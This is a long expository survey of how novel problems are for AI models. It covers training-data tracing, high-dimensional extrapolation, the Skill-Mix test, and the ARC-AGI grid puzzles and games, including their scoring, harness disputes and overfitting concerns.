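| Cipher with a likely or unlikely answer | GPT-4 | 51% | 13% |
| The same | o1 | 92% | 47% |
| Linguistics problem, original or disguised | Best models, including GPT-5 | About 59% | 48% |
| Python, or Brainfuck written directly | GPT-5.4 | 100% (best models) | 36% |
| Python, or Brainfuck with generators allowed | GPT-5.4 | 100% (best models) | 99% |

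The gap has closed for the strongest systems on some tests, at least when they can use tools, but it remains wide for weaker ones. On the esoteric languages, six coding agents scored between 11.3% and 99.7%, although their scores on SWE-bench Verified were all within seven points of each other. GPT-5 was the latest model tested on the hardest disguised linguistics problems, so the results don't show how the newest models would do.

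Whether the generators should count depends on the purpose of the test. In their drawing task, Wu and colleagues wanted to know whether a model could adapt the drawing procedure itself, so they forbade the similar shortcut of drawing the object upright and calling a ready-made function to rotate it. An employer who wants an agent to work with an in-house programming language has no reason to forbid generators, because turning an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one is a good way to solve it.

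### Tracing answers to training documents

All these experiments use a model's mistakes to infer what it has learned. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked at the training data instead. They used influence functions, which estimate how a model's answer would have changed if a particular document had carried slightly more weight in training. Retraining the model without each document in turn would be more direct, but it would take far too much computation.

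The study applied the method to two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and to a sample of 2.5 billion tokens of pretraining text. Some questions asked for facts, and others required simple mathematical reasoning, such as finding the slope of a line through two points.

For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and each question depended on a different set of documents. The influential documents for reasoning questions usually contained neither the answer nor the intermediate results, but they often showed how to solve that kind of problem, for instance with a formula or a piece of code. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to slope questions with different numbers.

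A model can answer a reasoning question without having seen the answer, by drawing on examples of the procedure. The evidence for this is limited to simple mathematics and a small part of the training text, and it relies on influence functions, which are approximations. But the sampling doesn't easily explain the contrast between factual and reasoning questions, since Ruis and colleagues searched the same documents for both. All the questions were of well-known kinds, so the result doesn't show how far the models could go beyond the procedures they had seen.

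### Is almost everything new in high dimensions?

One possible definition of "new" is purely geometric. Suppose each training example is a point in space, with one coordinate for each measured feature. The convex hull of the training data is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the points. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A test point inside the hull would then count as interpolation, and one outside it as extrapolation.

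In one dimension, nearly every new point falls inside. If someone has measured the heights of 999 people chosen at random, the chance that the next person is taller or shorter than all of them is only 2 in 1,000. With 1,000 independent measurements of each person, the chance that the next one falls within the range on every measurement is

$$0.998^{1000} \approx 13.5\%.$$

The hull is smaller than the box that these ranges define, so the chance of landing inside the hull is lower still.

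Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, used a sharper result. For points spread evenly through a ball in $d$ dimensions, when $d$ is large, a new point is likely to fall inside the hull only if the number of training points exceeds about

$$\frac{2^{d/2}}{d}.$$

With 100 dimensions, this is about 11 trillion points. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 dimensions, for which the formula gives about $10^{115}$ points. Real images are not spread evenly through a ball, but Balestriero and colleagues also found that test images fall outside the hull in standard image collections. They conclude that interpolation almost never happens in data with more than 100 dimensions.

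A new image can lie outside the convex hull of the training images even though real images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. For example, a circle is a one-dimensional curve, but any new point on it lies outside the polygon that joins the old points, however many there are.

The argument refutes the claim that neural networks can only interpolate in this sense, but it doesn't show that they handle unfamiliar problems well. For a network trained on pet photographs, a new photograph of a cat and an X-ray both lie outside the hull, but the network will probably recognize only the cat. If nearly every test item counts as extrapolation, we can't use the label to predict which ones a system will get right. Balestriero and colleagues themselves doubt that this definition is a useful guide to generalization.

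### New combinations of known skills

*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) tests models on random combinations of individually familiar language skills. The model must write a short text on a randomly chosen topic that shows several skills at once, such as metaphor and a particular form of logical argument. The number of possible combinations grows so quickly with the number of skills combined that most cannot have appeared in training.

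Take 100 skills and 100 topics. There are 75,287,520 ways to choose five skills from 100, so with the topics there are about 7.5 billion possible tasks. That alone doesn't make the tasks new, since a corpus of 10 trillion tokens contains 100 billion passages of 100 tokens each. One also has to know how rare the skills are. Suppose each skill appears in 1% of passages and each topic in 0.1%, all independently. The expected number of passages that contain a given topic together with $k$ given skills is then

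$$10^{11} \times 0.001 \times 0.01^k.$$

| Skills combined | Possible tasks | Expected passages per task | Tasks seen at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 495,000 | 10,000 | Nearly all |
| 3 | 16 million | 100 | Nearly all |
| 4 | 392 million | 1 | 63% |
| 5 | 7.5 billion | 0.01 | 1% |

GPT-4 produced acceptable texts for a reasonable share of the tasks that combined five skills. Under these assumptions, it could have seen only about one in 100 of the combinations before, so it must have composed most of the texts without an example to copy.

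The result is sensitive to the assumptions. If each skill appears in 2% of passages instead of 1%, the share of five-skill tasks seen at least once rises from 1% to 27%. Skills also tend to occur together, as metaphor and irony do in fiction, so some combinations are much more common than calculated. Yu and colleagues partly deal with this by leaving out very common skills.

New combinations differ in how demanding they are. A writer can often put a metaphor in one sentence and an argument in the next without either affecting the other, although the test's length limit makes this harder. In a long Brainfuck program, each step depends on the state in which the previous one left the memory, and a single mistake can ruin everything after it. The models that failed at Brainfuck could use the algorithms, since the same problems are easy in Python, but they could not reliably combine them with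 Brainfuck's rules.

### Which distance matters?

The measure of distance that best fits these results is how much of the solution procedure a system still has to work out. The priors term in Chollet's formula rests on the same idea. Differences in wording or topic measure this distance poorly, as Spiesberger and colleagues showed with semantic duplicates and with texts that were only similar.

By this standard, a school problem with new numbers is barely new to a model that has learned the method. A text that must use five skills at once is newer, because the model has to combine skills it already knows. A problem whose method appears nowhere in the training data is newer still, though even that method may consist of familiar steps, as many first proofs of open conjectures do.

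GPT-4 decoded likely messages more often than unlikely ones, even though both required the same steps, so an unfamiliar procedure does not explain every failure. A system can have a procedure and still apply it less reliably when the correct output is unusual. A tester therefore has to vary the procedure and the familiarity of the material separately, because otherwise a low score could come from either.

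The distance also depends on the harness. When GPT-5.4 wrote Brainfuck by hand, most of the 80 problems were too far from what it knew. When it was allowed to write Python first, it had to work out how to translate between the two languages, but it could then reuse that work on later problems.

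## ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2: grid puzzles with an unseen rule

Chollet published the first ARC puzzles in 2019 with his definition of intelligence, as an initial attempt to measure it. A puzzle usually shows three pairs of input and output grids, and the solver has to apply the unstated rule behind them to a new input. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours.

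An invented example shows the form:

| | Input grid | Output grid |
|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | A green square of four cells and a blue bar of two | The green square alone |
| Pair 2 | A red row of three cells and a single blue cell | The red row alone |
| Pair 3 | A yellow L of five cells and a red bar of two | The yellow L alone |
| Test | A grey cross of five cells and a green bar of three | ? |

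The rule is to keep the largest shape and erase the rest, so the answer is a grid with only the grey cross. The solver gets two attempts, and an answer counts only if the grid size and every cell are correct. The next puzzle will have a different rule, such as completing a symmetrical pattern or extending a line until it hits a wall. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, keeps this format but has more complex rules.

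### What a solver has to know already

The puzzles contain no words and require no facts about the world. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, they assume only Core Knowledge, which consists of basic concepts that children acquire very early, typically before the age of four. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and her colleagues studied these concepts in people. Chollet's 2019 paper sorts them into four groups:

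- objects, such as the idea that a shape holds together and still exists when another shape covers part of it
- agents with goals, such as a line that seems to find its way from a start to an end
- numbers, such as counting shapes and comparing their sizes
- geometry, such as symmetry, rotation, and the difference between inside and outside

Prior knowledge lowers a system's score in Chollet's formula, so he wanted tasks for which people and machines could start with the same relevant knowledge. A history question would favour whoever had read more, but almost everyone knows what a shape is. A machine has to get this knowledge from its developer or its training. The public training puzzles are meant to cover every concept the hidden ones need, and Vakde observes in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* that they contain every concept used in the evaluation puzzles.

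So a hidden puzzle's rule combines familiar concepts in a new way, just as a *Skill-Mix* text combines five familiar skills. But in ARC, the solver must also discover which concepts to combine.

### Who gets to see the puzzles

ARC-AGI-2 has four sets of puzzles, whose sizes and purposes *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) describes.

| Set | Puzzles | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Public training | 1,000 | Learning the format and the concepts |
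| Public evaluation | 120 | Developers' own tests |
| Semi-private | 120 | Official scores for commercial models |
| Private | 120 | Final ranking in the annual contest |

When ARC Prize tests a commercial model, it sends the semi-private puzzles to the developer's computers, and *ARC Prize 2025* acknowledges some risk of a leak. The private puzzles stay on the contest's machines, where entries run without internet access. Hiding both sets only partly meets Chollet's developer-aware standard, because developers can still train their systems on similar puzzles.

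Contest entries also face tight limits on time and hardware. The entry described in Nguyen and Trinh's *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) had twelve hours on four modest graphics processors to solve all 240 hidden puzzles, or about 340 test grids. One of its models produced about 490 tokens per second, which allowed about 62,000 tokens per grid. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which has no such limits, used 138,000 tokens on a single ARC-AGI-1 puzzle.

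The 100% score for human panels on ARC-AGI-2 is partly a result of how ARC Prize chose the puzzles. Between two and ten people from the general public tried each puzzle, and ARC Prize kept only puzzles that at least two of them solved. The average score of 60% is the better comparison for a typical person.

### How the scores rose

| Date | Test | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | Best contest entry | 55.5% |
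| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | OpenAI's o3 (preview version) | Over 75% |
| November 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Contest winner, NVARC | 24.03% |
| December 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Poetiq's harness with Gemini 3 Pro | 54% |
| November 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | Several leading models | 98.5% |
| November 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Contest winner, Fields Model | 91.25% |

The best entries in the first public contest, in 2020, were mostly program-search systems, according to *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026). Their developers wrote a small language of grid operations, such as "rotate", "crop" and "keep the largest shape". The system tried programs built from these operations until one turned every example input into its output, then ran that program on the test input.

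This works well when the rule is short in the developer's language. But with 100 operations, there are 100 million sequences of four and a trillion sequences of six, so searching for longer rules soon becomes impractical. Scores rose only slowly for several years. The method also depends heavily on the developer to think of the useful operations in advance.

Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* introduces AlexNot, a recent system of this type that has no neural network. It scored 13.33% on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, using about 30 seconds of CPU time per puzzle. That is close to the 12.64% that earned third place in the 2025 contest, though the contest used private puzzles, which developers could not see while building their systems. When Case and Danger combined AlexNot with NVARC, the pair scored 31.53%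 on the contest's leaderboard, so the two must often solve different puzzles.

### Training during the test

ARC Prize (2024) reports that the best score on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 33% to 55.5% during the 2024 contest. The winning team, the ARChitects, used test-time training, which adjusts a language model's parameters again for each new puzzle.

A puzzle offers only about three examples to train on. One way to get more is to hide the output of one pair, treat the remaining pairs as the examples, and train the model to produce the hidden output. Three pairs give three practice puzzles. Rotating and reflecting each one gives eight orientations, for a total of 24 puzzles, and swapping the colours gives many more. After this training, the ARChitects' model proposed several answers to the real test grid. The system ranked them by the probability the model assigned to each one across different orientations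 of the puzzle.

NVARC won the 2025 contest with the same approach and a much larger supply of machine-made puzzles. Its grid model trained on 3.26 million samples, counting altered copies, before it was tested on any hidden puzzle. Test-time training comes closer than most methods to what Chollet wanted to measure, since the system learns something from the puzzle itself. But we can't tell from the score alone how much of it came from that learning and how much from the 3.26 million samples.

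### Reasoning and refinement

In December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored over 75% on ARC-AGI-1 (The Decoder, *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, 2025). Before it answers, a reasoning model can propose a rule in words, check it against the example pairs and try another if that rule fails. ARC Prize (2025) considered the arrival of such systems comparable in importance to the invention of language models.

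Scores fell again on ARC-AGI-2 because its rules were harder. During 2025, the main way to raise them was the refinement loop, in which a system writes a candidate solution, tests it on the example pairs, and uses the errors to write a better one. Jeremy Berman's version wrote the candidates in English, while Eric Pang's wrote them in Python and saved useful code for later puzzles.

The company Poetiq built a refinement loop around Gemini 3 Pro that raised the model's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, but also raised the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to about $31. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) compares this with Gemini 3 Deep Think, Google's slower and more thorough version of the model, which scored 45% at $77 per puzzle. Poetiq's loop therefore used extra computation better than Deep Think did.

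ARC puzzles suit refinement because the example pairs provide a built-in check on candidate programs. Many unfamiliar problems have no such check. Even in ARC, a program can reproduce every example and still give the wrong answer on the test grid.

By November 2026, leading commercial models had almost solved both tests. ARC Prize's *Results* lists ten entries, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, that scored exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. So many identical scores suggest that these models fail the same one or two puzzles, which may be faulty or ambiguous, and that the test can no longer distinguish between the models. On ARC-AGI-2, GPT-6.2 led with 95.8%.

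The contest entries caught up in the same year. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* (2026) set a target of 85% on the private puzzles, and Faisal reports that four teams passed it. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, won with 91.25%. All the winning systems are open source and run offline, so by the end of 2026 solving most of these puzzles no longer required a commercial model.

Nguyen and Trinh's entry did not win, but their account shows that some of the gains came from better open models. Qwen3.8-27B, which Alibaba released in August 2026, scored about 42% when ARC Prize tested it without the contest's time limit, well above the previous year's winning score. Within the limit, the model first scored 26.81% for Nguyen and Trinh. They then trained it on its own correct solutions, changed the order in which it worked on the puzzles, and had it write a program after each answer and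 check the program on the examples. The score rose to 44.03%, and they attribute most of the gain to how they ran the model, not to the training.

Nguyen and Trinh got their best score, 56.67%, with a larger model that had too many parameters to run efficiently in the available memory. The model has many specialized parts, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. They deleted the experts that mattered least for such puzzles, which freed memory to work on more puzzles at once. These results fit ARC Prize's view in December 2025 that raising accuracy on the grid puzzles had become mainly an engineering problem.

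### Did the models already know the format?

ARC Prize sends a grid to a language model as rows of numbers, with instructions that mention neither ARC nor colours. But when ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning included the line "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." In ARC's colour code, 3 is green and 6 is magenta, which can't be inferred from the numbers alone. Even a model that knew the ten colours but not their order would have only a 1 in 90 chance of matching both by luck.

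The line is strong evidence that the model's training data included a lot of ARC material. This is within the rules, because ARC Prize publishes the training puzzles for developers to use. The line also means that the model recognized the kind of test it was taking, though it doesn't show that the model had seen a hidden puzzle.

ARC Prize believes that this familiarity has made its two grid tests easier, and calls the problem overfitting on knowledge. In ordinary overfitting, a model memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones, so a hidden test set exposes the problem. Here the model does well on the hidden set too, because the hidden puzzles closely resemble the public ones and the model has practised on a lot of similar material. Its high score overstates how well it would handle other kinds of problems. Spiesberger and colleagues deliberately produced the same pattern,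 which they call shallow generalization, by training on duplicates.

ARC Prize says it doesn't know how much this familiarity adds to the scores, but Nguyen and Trinh's experiments with NVARC's model give one rough indication. Further training on 1,920 records of real ARC puzzles raised the model's average score on the semi-private set from 28.96% to 31.72%. Training on up to 95,993 machine-made puzzles produced an average no better than training on the real ones alone.

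Extra practice therefore brought only a small gain, but this is weak evidence that practice matters little. The model had already trained on millions of samples, so it may have had little left to learn. The machine-made puzzles also differed from the real ones. For example, the output grid had the same dimensions as the input in only 10% of their pairs, compared with 70% in the public evaluation set.

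Performance on a different format is a more direct test of overfitting. In November 2026, Thinking Machines' model Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but only 2.55% on the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3. The games also require planning and memory, and scores depend heavily on the harness, so unfamiliarity can't explain the whole gap. Still, anyone who took the grid scores as a measure of general ability to handle new problems would have expected a higher score on the games.

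### Small models trained from scratch

A language model is trained on so much text that it is hard to tell what in a grid puzzle is new to it. Several researchers have avoided this problem by training very small networks without any text.

| System | Parameters | Training data | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | Only the puzzle it is solving | 20% | 4% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | ARC puzzles | 45% | 8% |
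| Vakde's model | Small | ARC puzzles | 44% | 7% |

CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, applies Occam's razor to each puzzle. It starts with a randomly initialized network and adjusts the parameters for about 20 minutes to find the shortest description of the given grids. The resulting network also fills in the missing output. In the invented puzzle, "keep the largest shape" is a much shorter description than a list of the cells in all three outputs, and unlike the list, it also gives an answer for the test grid.

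The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, trains on other ARC puzzles. It guesses the output grid and then improves the guess in up to 16 rounds, using the same small network each time. Vakde's model, a small network of the kind used in language models, trains on the public puzzles and on the example pairs of the puzzles it has to solve. The whole run took an hour and a half on one graphics card and cost 67 cents.

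These systems show that a solver can infer some unseen rules without broad knowledge. CompressARC's 20% score is especially good evidence because the system can't have learned from other puzzles. It does have priors, since its designers built some of the puzzles' symmetries into the network, but they can describe those priors much more precisely than a language model's developer can describe what the model knew.

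The same results also weaken ARC-AGI-1 as a test of general ability. A network trained only on ARC puzzles can score 45%, so that score is not evidence that a system can do anything else. Early versions of such networks scored only 7 to 8% on ARC-AGI-2, which suggested that its puzzles required more than practice with the format. Faisal reports that in 2026 a network of 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard. The leading commercial models still score much higher, which could be due to either broader reasoning ability or far more practice.

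### The right grid from the wrong rule

ARC scores only the output grid, so a solver gets full credit for a correct answer even if it didn't use the intended rule. The invented puzzle can be solved this way. In ARC's colour code, blue is 1, red is 2, green is 3, yellow is 4 and grey is 5, and the largest shape always has the highest number, including in the test grid. A model that reads the grids as numbers could keep the shape with the highest number and get the right answer without comparing sizes. It would then fail on a grid with a large blue shape and a small green one.

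The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and her colleagues looked for such cases in *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025). They used ConceptARC, a collection of fairly easy ARC-format puzzles grouped by concept, such as "inside and outside" or "top and bottom". They asked reasoning models, including o3, to state the rule as well as produce the output grid, and then judged whether each rule captured the intended concept.

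When the models received the grids as text, some matched people's accuracy, but their rules relied on surface features and missed the intended concept much more often than people's rules. When the models received images instead, their accuracy fell sharply, although many of their stated rules were still the intended ones. They had apparently understood these puzzles but could not apply the rule correctly to the grid. Accuracy alone therefore overestimated the models' grasp of the concepts with text and underestimated it with images.

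This evidence is indirect, because a model's stated rule may differ from whatever produced its answer. The models also date from 2025, and later ones may rely less on shortcuts. Still, the study gives a reason to doubt that a model that solves one puzzle will solve others with the same concept.

A test-maker can reduce the problem by choosing examples that rule out the likely shortcuts. Nguyen and Trinh did this in their machine-made puzzles. They drew new colours for every pair, so that no rule could depend on a particular colour, and rejected any puzzle that one of 12 simple shortcut programs could solve. They also listed rules similar to the intended one and required each to give a wrong output on at least two of the puzzle's six pairs. A model could still find a shortcut they had not tested.

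## ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

In ARC's grid puzzles, the solver sees all the examples at the start and has to find the rule that connects them. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, consists of 135 small video games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by playing.

### How the games work

The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Each game uses some of seven actions: five keys, an undo, and a click on a chosen cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so reflexes don't matter. A model receives the grid as text, with a short prompt that begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win."

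ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a game code-named cd82, which has a bucket, some paint, and a target pattern in the top left corner. One key turns the bucket and another dips it. The bucket's direction determines which side gets the paint, so to reproduce the target, the player has to turn the bucket the right way before dipping it.

Each game has several levels. The first introduces the controls, and random play sometimes completes it. Later levels combine the rules from earlier ones.

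The designers assumed only the core knowledge behind the grid puzzles, plus simple physics such as gravity and bouncing. They left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green meaning "go". They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. This test resembles the comparisons of program length in Chollet's formula, but it is lenient. A program that solves both games can hardly be shorter than the longer of the two separate solutions, so it can be 50% shorter than the two combined only if practically the same program solves both. Two games that share half their rules would therefore pass as different.

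The Foundation published 25 games as a demonstration. It keeps 55 semi-private games for testing commercial models and 55 private ones for its annual contest. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently. The Foundation made this change because it suspected overfitting on the grid puzzles.

Before the launch, 486 members of the public tried 414 candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people attempted each game, once each, without instructions, and the median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. A game could enter the set only if at least two of the ten finished every level, and this is the sense in which people can solve all the games. OpenAI estimates from the published game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

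### Scoring by actions

The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people who were also seeing the game for the first time. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for as long as it likes between moves. The human baseline for a level, $h$, is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. If the player needs $a$ actions, the level score is

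$$S = \min\left(1.15, \frac{h}{a}\right)^2.$$

Suppose the baseline for a level of the bucket game is 20 actions. A model that quickly finds out what the keys do and finishes in 25 actions gets $(20/25)^2 = 64\%$. One that uses 20 actions on a wrong idea and finishes in 40 gets 25%. ARC Prize stops a model after five times the baseline, here 100 actions, when it could score only 4%.

The game score is a weighted average in which level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on. For a game with $n$ levels, of which the player completes the first $k$, it is

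$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}, \; \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l \, S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right).$$

The first term stops a player from making up for unfinished levels by being very fast on the others. The benchmark score is the average over all games. Here is an invented game with five levels:

| Level and weight | Human baseline | Player's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
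|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 132% | 1.32 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 64% | 1.28 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | Not completed | 0% | 0 |
| 5 | 50 | Not completed | 0% | 0 |

The weights add up to 15, so the game score is 3.35/15, or about 22%. The cap for completing three levels would be 6/15, or 40%. (The technical report, *ARC-AGI-3*, is inconsistent about the maximum for a single level. Its text gives 115%, but its formula allows $1.15^2$, or 132%.)

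Because of the squaring, a player that finished every level of every game with three times the baseline number of actions would score only 11%, so the score is not a completion rate.

### From below 1% to 100%

ARC Prize now tests models with two harnesses. According to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward the notes a model selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning from move to move, and it condenses long records so the model can reuse earlier work. The table gives scores on the semi-private games. Scores from before September come from the official harness of the time.

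| 2026 | Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Faisal reports the Standard scores for the last three models. ARC Prize lists its results without naming the harness, but its figures for GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 Argon match the adapter scores Faisal reports. The 97.7% for Fable 5.2 is presumably an adapter score too. The ranking depends on the harness, since Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points under the Standard harness but trails it by about 2 points under the adapter.

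Smaller models have not caught up. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, scored 2.82% in October. The team Tufa Labs won the annual contest, where entries run offline on limited hardware, with a score of 72.56%.

### What went wrong in the spring

To find out why the early scores were so low, ARC Prize examined 160 replays of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on the public games. Coding agents compared each model's reasoning with a written strategy for the game, and people checked the findings. GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the official test, so ARC Prize used a separate run that prompted the model to explain its moves.

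Most often, a model noticed what an action did but not what it was for. By its sixth move in the bucket game, Opus 4.7 had seen that one key turned the bucket and another applied paint. It never connected either action with the target pattern, and it scored 0%.

Both models also mistook the games for ones they knew from training. GPT-5.5 treated one game as Breakout and looked for falling sand in the bucket game, then wasted actions testing rules from those other games. Prior knowledge can therefore hurt performance when a problem only looks familiar. Chollet's formula does not capture this, because its priors term counts only knowledge that helps.

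Models sometimes finished a level without understanding it. In a game called ka59, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions while assuming that a click teleported its character. The second level required matching shapes and pushing objects, but the model kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

ARC Prize observed that Opus 4.7 settled early on a theory, often a wrong one, whereas GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea and then dropped it. In a game about mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 named the mirror effect but went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

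Some of GPT-5.5's wavering may have come from the harness, which discarded a model's private reasoning after every move. A model could find the right idea and lose it one move later. This explanation fits Opus 4.7 less well, since it held on to its wrong theories for a long time.

### Fewer actions than people

With the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems could finish the games, because the systems would need to explore more. Instead, it found that leading models usually play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out the rules. Whether these models understand the game at all therefore affects their scores more than the squaring in the formula does.

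The baseline is the median of ordinary people on a first attempt, so beating it does not take expert play. Astra needed less experience than people did to learn the games, but it cost much more. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one completed.

### The dispute over the harness

ARC Prize originally gave every model the same prompt and minimal interface, with no tools. It wanted to measure how a system handles a problem that nobody has prepared it for, which is the developer-aware standard in Chollet's paper. A harness can contain a lot of human preparation. To show this, ARC Prize released one that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human solutions.

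The Foundation also had evidence that less blatant preparation does not carry over to other games. It hired researchers to build general harnesses while they could see only three of the games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set. A harness from Duke University lets a model search the record of its past moves with Python code. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, which shows that the model could read the grids and use the controls. On another game the model scored 0% with or without the harness, so a harness that makes one game solvable may not help at all on another.

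OpenAI objected in July that the minimal interface was not neutral. Its models learn to reason privately before they reply, and its own products keep that reasoning in the conversation. ARC Prize's harness deleted the reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. A single grid has 4,096 cells, so the model could see at most about 42 past grids.

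GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens, when OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and summarized old material instead of deleting it. OpenAI calls these ordinary settings and uses them in ChatGPT and its coding product. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but the comparison is unsound because Opus 5's score came from the harder semi-private games.

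In the same article, Chollet largely accepts OpenAI's argument. He considers a setting fair if the company did not develop it for ARC-AGI-3 and every customer can use it. He still rules out any harness that was built for the benchmark or contains knowledge of its format. He concedes that using different settings for different companies makes comparisons less equal, but he accepts this if ARC Prize reports the settings and the cost. Since September, the Foundation has published both scores.

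Chollet's distinction makes sense if the aim is to test how a system handles something new. Unlike a hand-written strategy, saved reasoning adds nothing to the model's priors, because it contains only what the model worked out during the game. The adapter score is therefore the better estimate of what a deployed model can learn in an unfamiliar game, while the Standard score measures how well a model does when it has to keep its own notes.

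Many harnesses fall between these two cases. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists several self-reported scores of 99 to 100% on the public games by July, when the official record was below 8% for most of the month. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Claude models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened, and use it to plan their moves. They used a second model to rerun games that scored below 80 and kept the better result, which inflates the average. But they did not change the models' parameters, so models of that period could already play these games well under the right conditions.

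Near-perfect scores on the public games are weak evidence of how well a system will play the hidden ones, because its builders could see the public games. One prizewinner in the contest's June round reported that results on the public games did not reliably predict scores on the hidden ones. Tufa Labs, which won that round with a small open model, told ARC Prize that hand-crafted tools had made the model play worse.

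### Why did the scores rise so fast?

This is partly because the test had been measuring memory handling. GPT-6 Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% with the adapter at all six levels of reasoning effort, including none, but at most 62.7% with the Standard harness. So for this model, keeping its earlier work mattered far more than thinking longer about each move.

An odd pattern in the Standard results supports the same conclusion. Astra scored 35.2% with private reasoning switched off but only 17.5% at low effort. A likely reason is that without private reasoning the model has to think in its visible reply, which this harness keeps, whereas at low effort it thinks in private, and the harness doesn't keep that reasoning.

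Early results with harnesses suggest that the models of March 2026 were much better at the games than their official scores implied. The Duke group reported 50.2% on the public games that month, when no model scored above 0.5% officially. The official scores come from hidden games, which are harder, but that is unlikely to explain a 50-point gap.

But memory handling can't explain the whole rise. Scores under the minimal harness rose from 0.5% in March to 81.2% in November. With retained reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% on the easier public games, while Astra scored 99.9% on harder ones five weeks later. The newer models must have become better at playing, at taking notes, or at both.

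They may have improved because the format had become familiar. Developers have had 25 public games to study since March, and a few preview games since July 2025. A developer could generate thousands of similar games and train a model on them. ARC Prize calls this domain-specific overfitting and tries to discount it, but it can't inspect the training data of commercial models. Hiding the test games helps only as far as they differ from games developers can invent, and two fairly similar games would pass ARC Prize's novelty check.

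No published evidence shows that this happened. ARC Prize's evidence for the grid puzzles was that Gemini used a colour code the prompt never mentioned, and it has reported nothing similar for the games. Practice on the grid puzzles alone was evidently not enough to prepare a model for the games, since Inkling 2 Small did well on the puzzles but scored under 3% on the games.

The best evidence for broader generalization comes from how the newer models play. *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* (The Decoder) reports that Claude Opus 5 translated games into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections, which testers had not seen a model do before. *Claude Opus 5* (ARC Prize, 2026) adds that the model completed five public games that no earlier model had beaten in official tests.

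GPT-6 Astra went further and invented a compact notation for each game. One of its notes reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which records the turn, the player's position and direction, and that the player is carrying nothing. In a separate test where it could run code, Astra played a maze game with guards. It first wrote a program to find routes, then added programs for combat and moving patrols, and one that checked its predictions against the screen. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had failed because they lacked this kind of working model of the rules.

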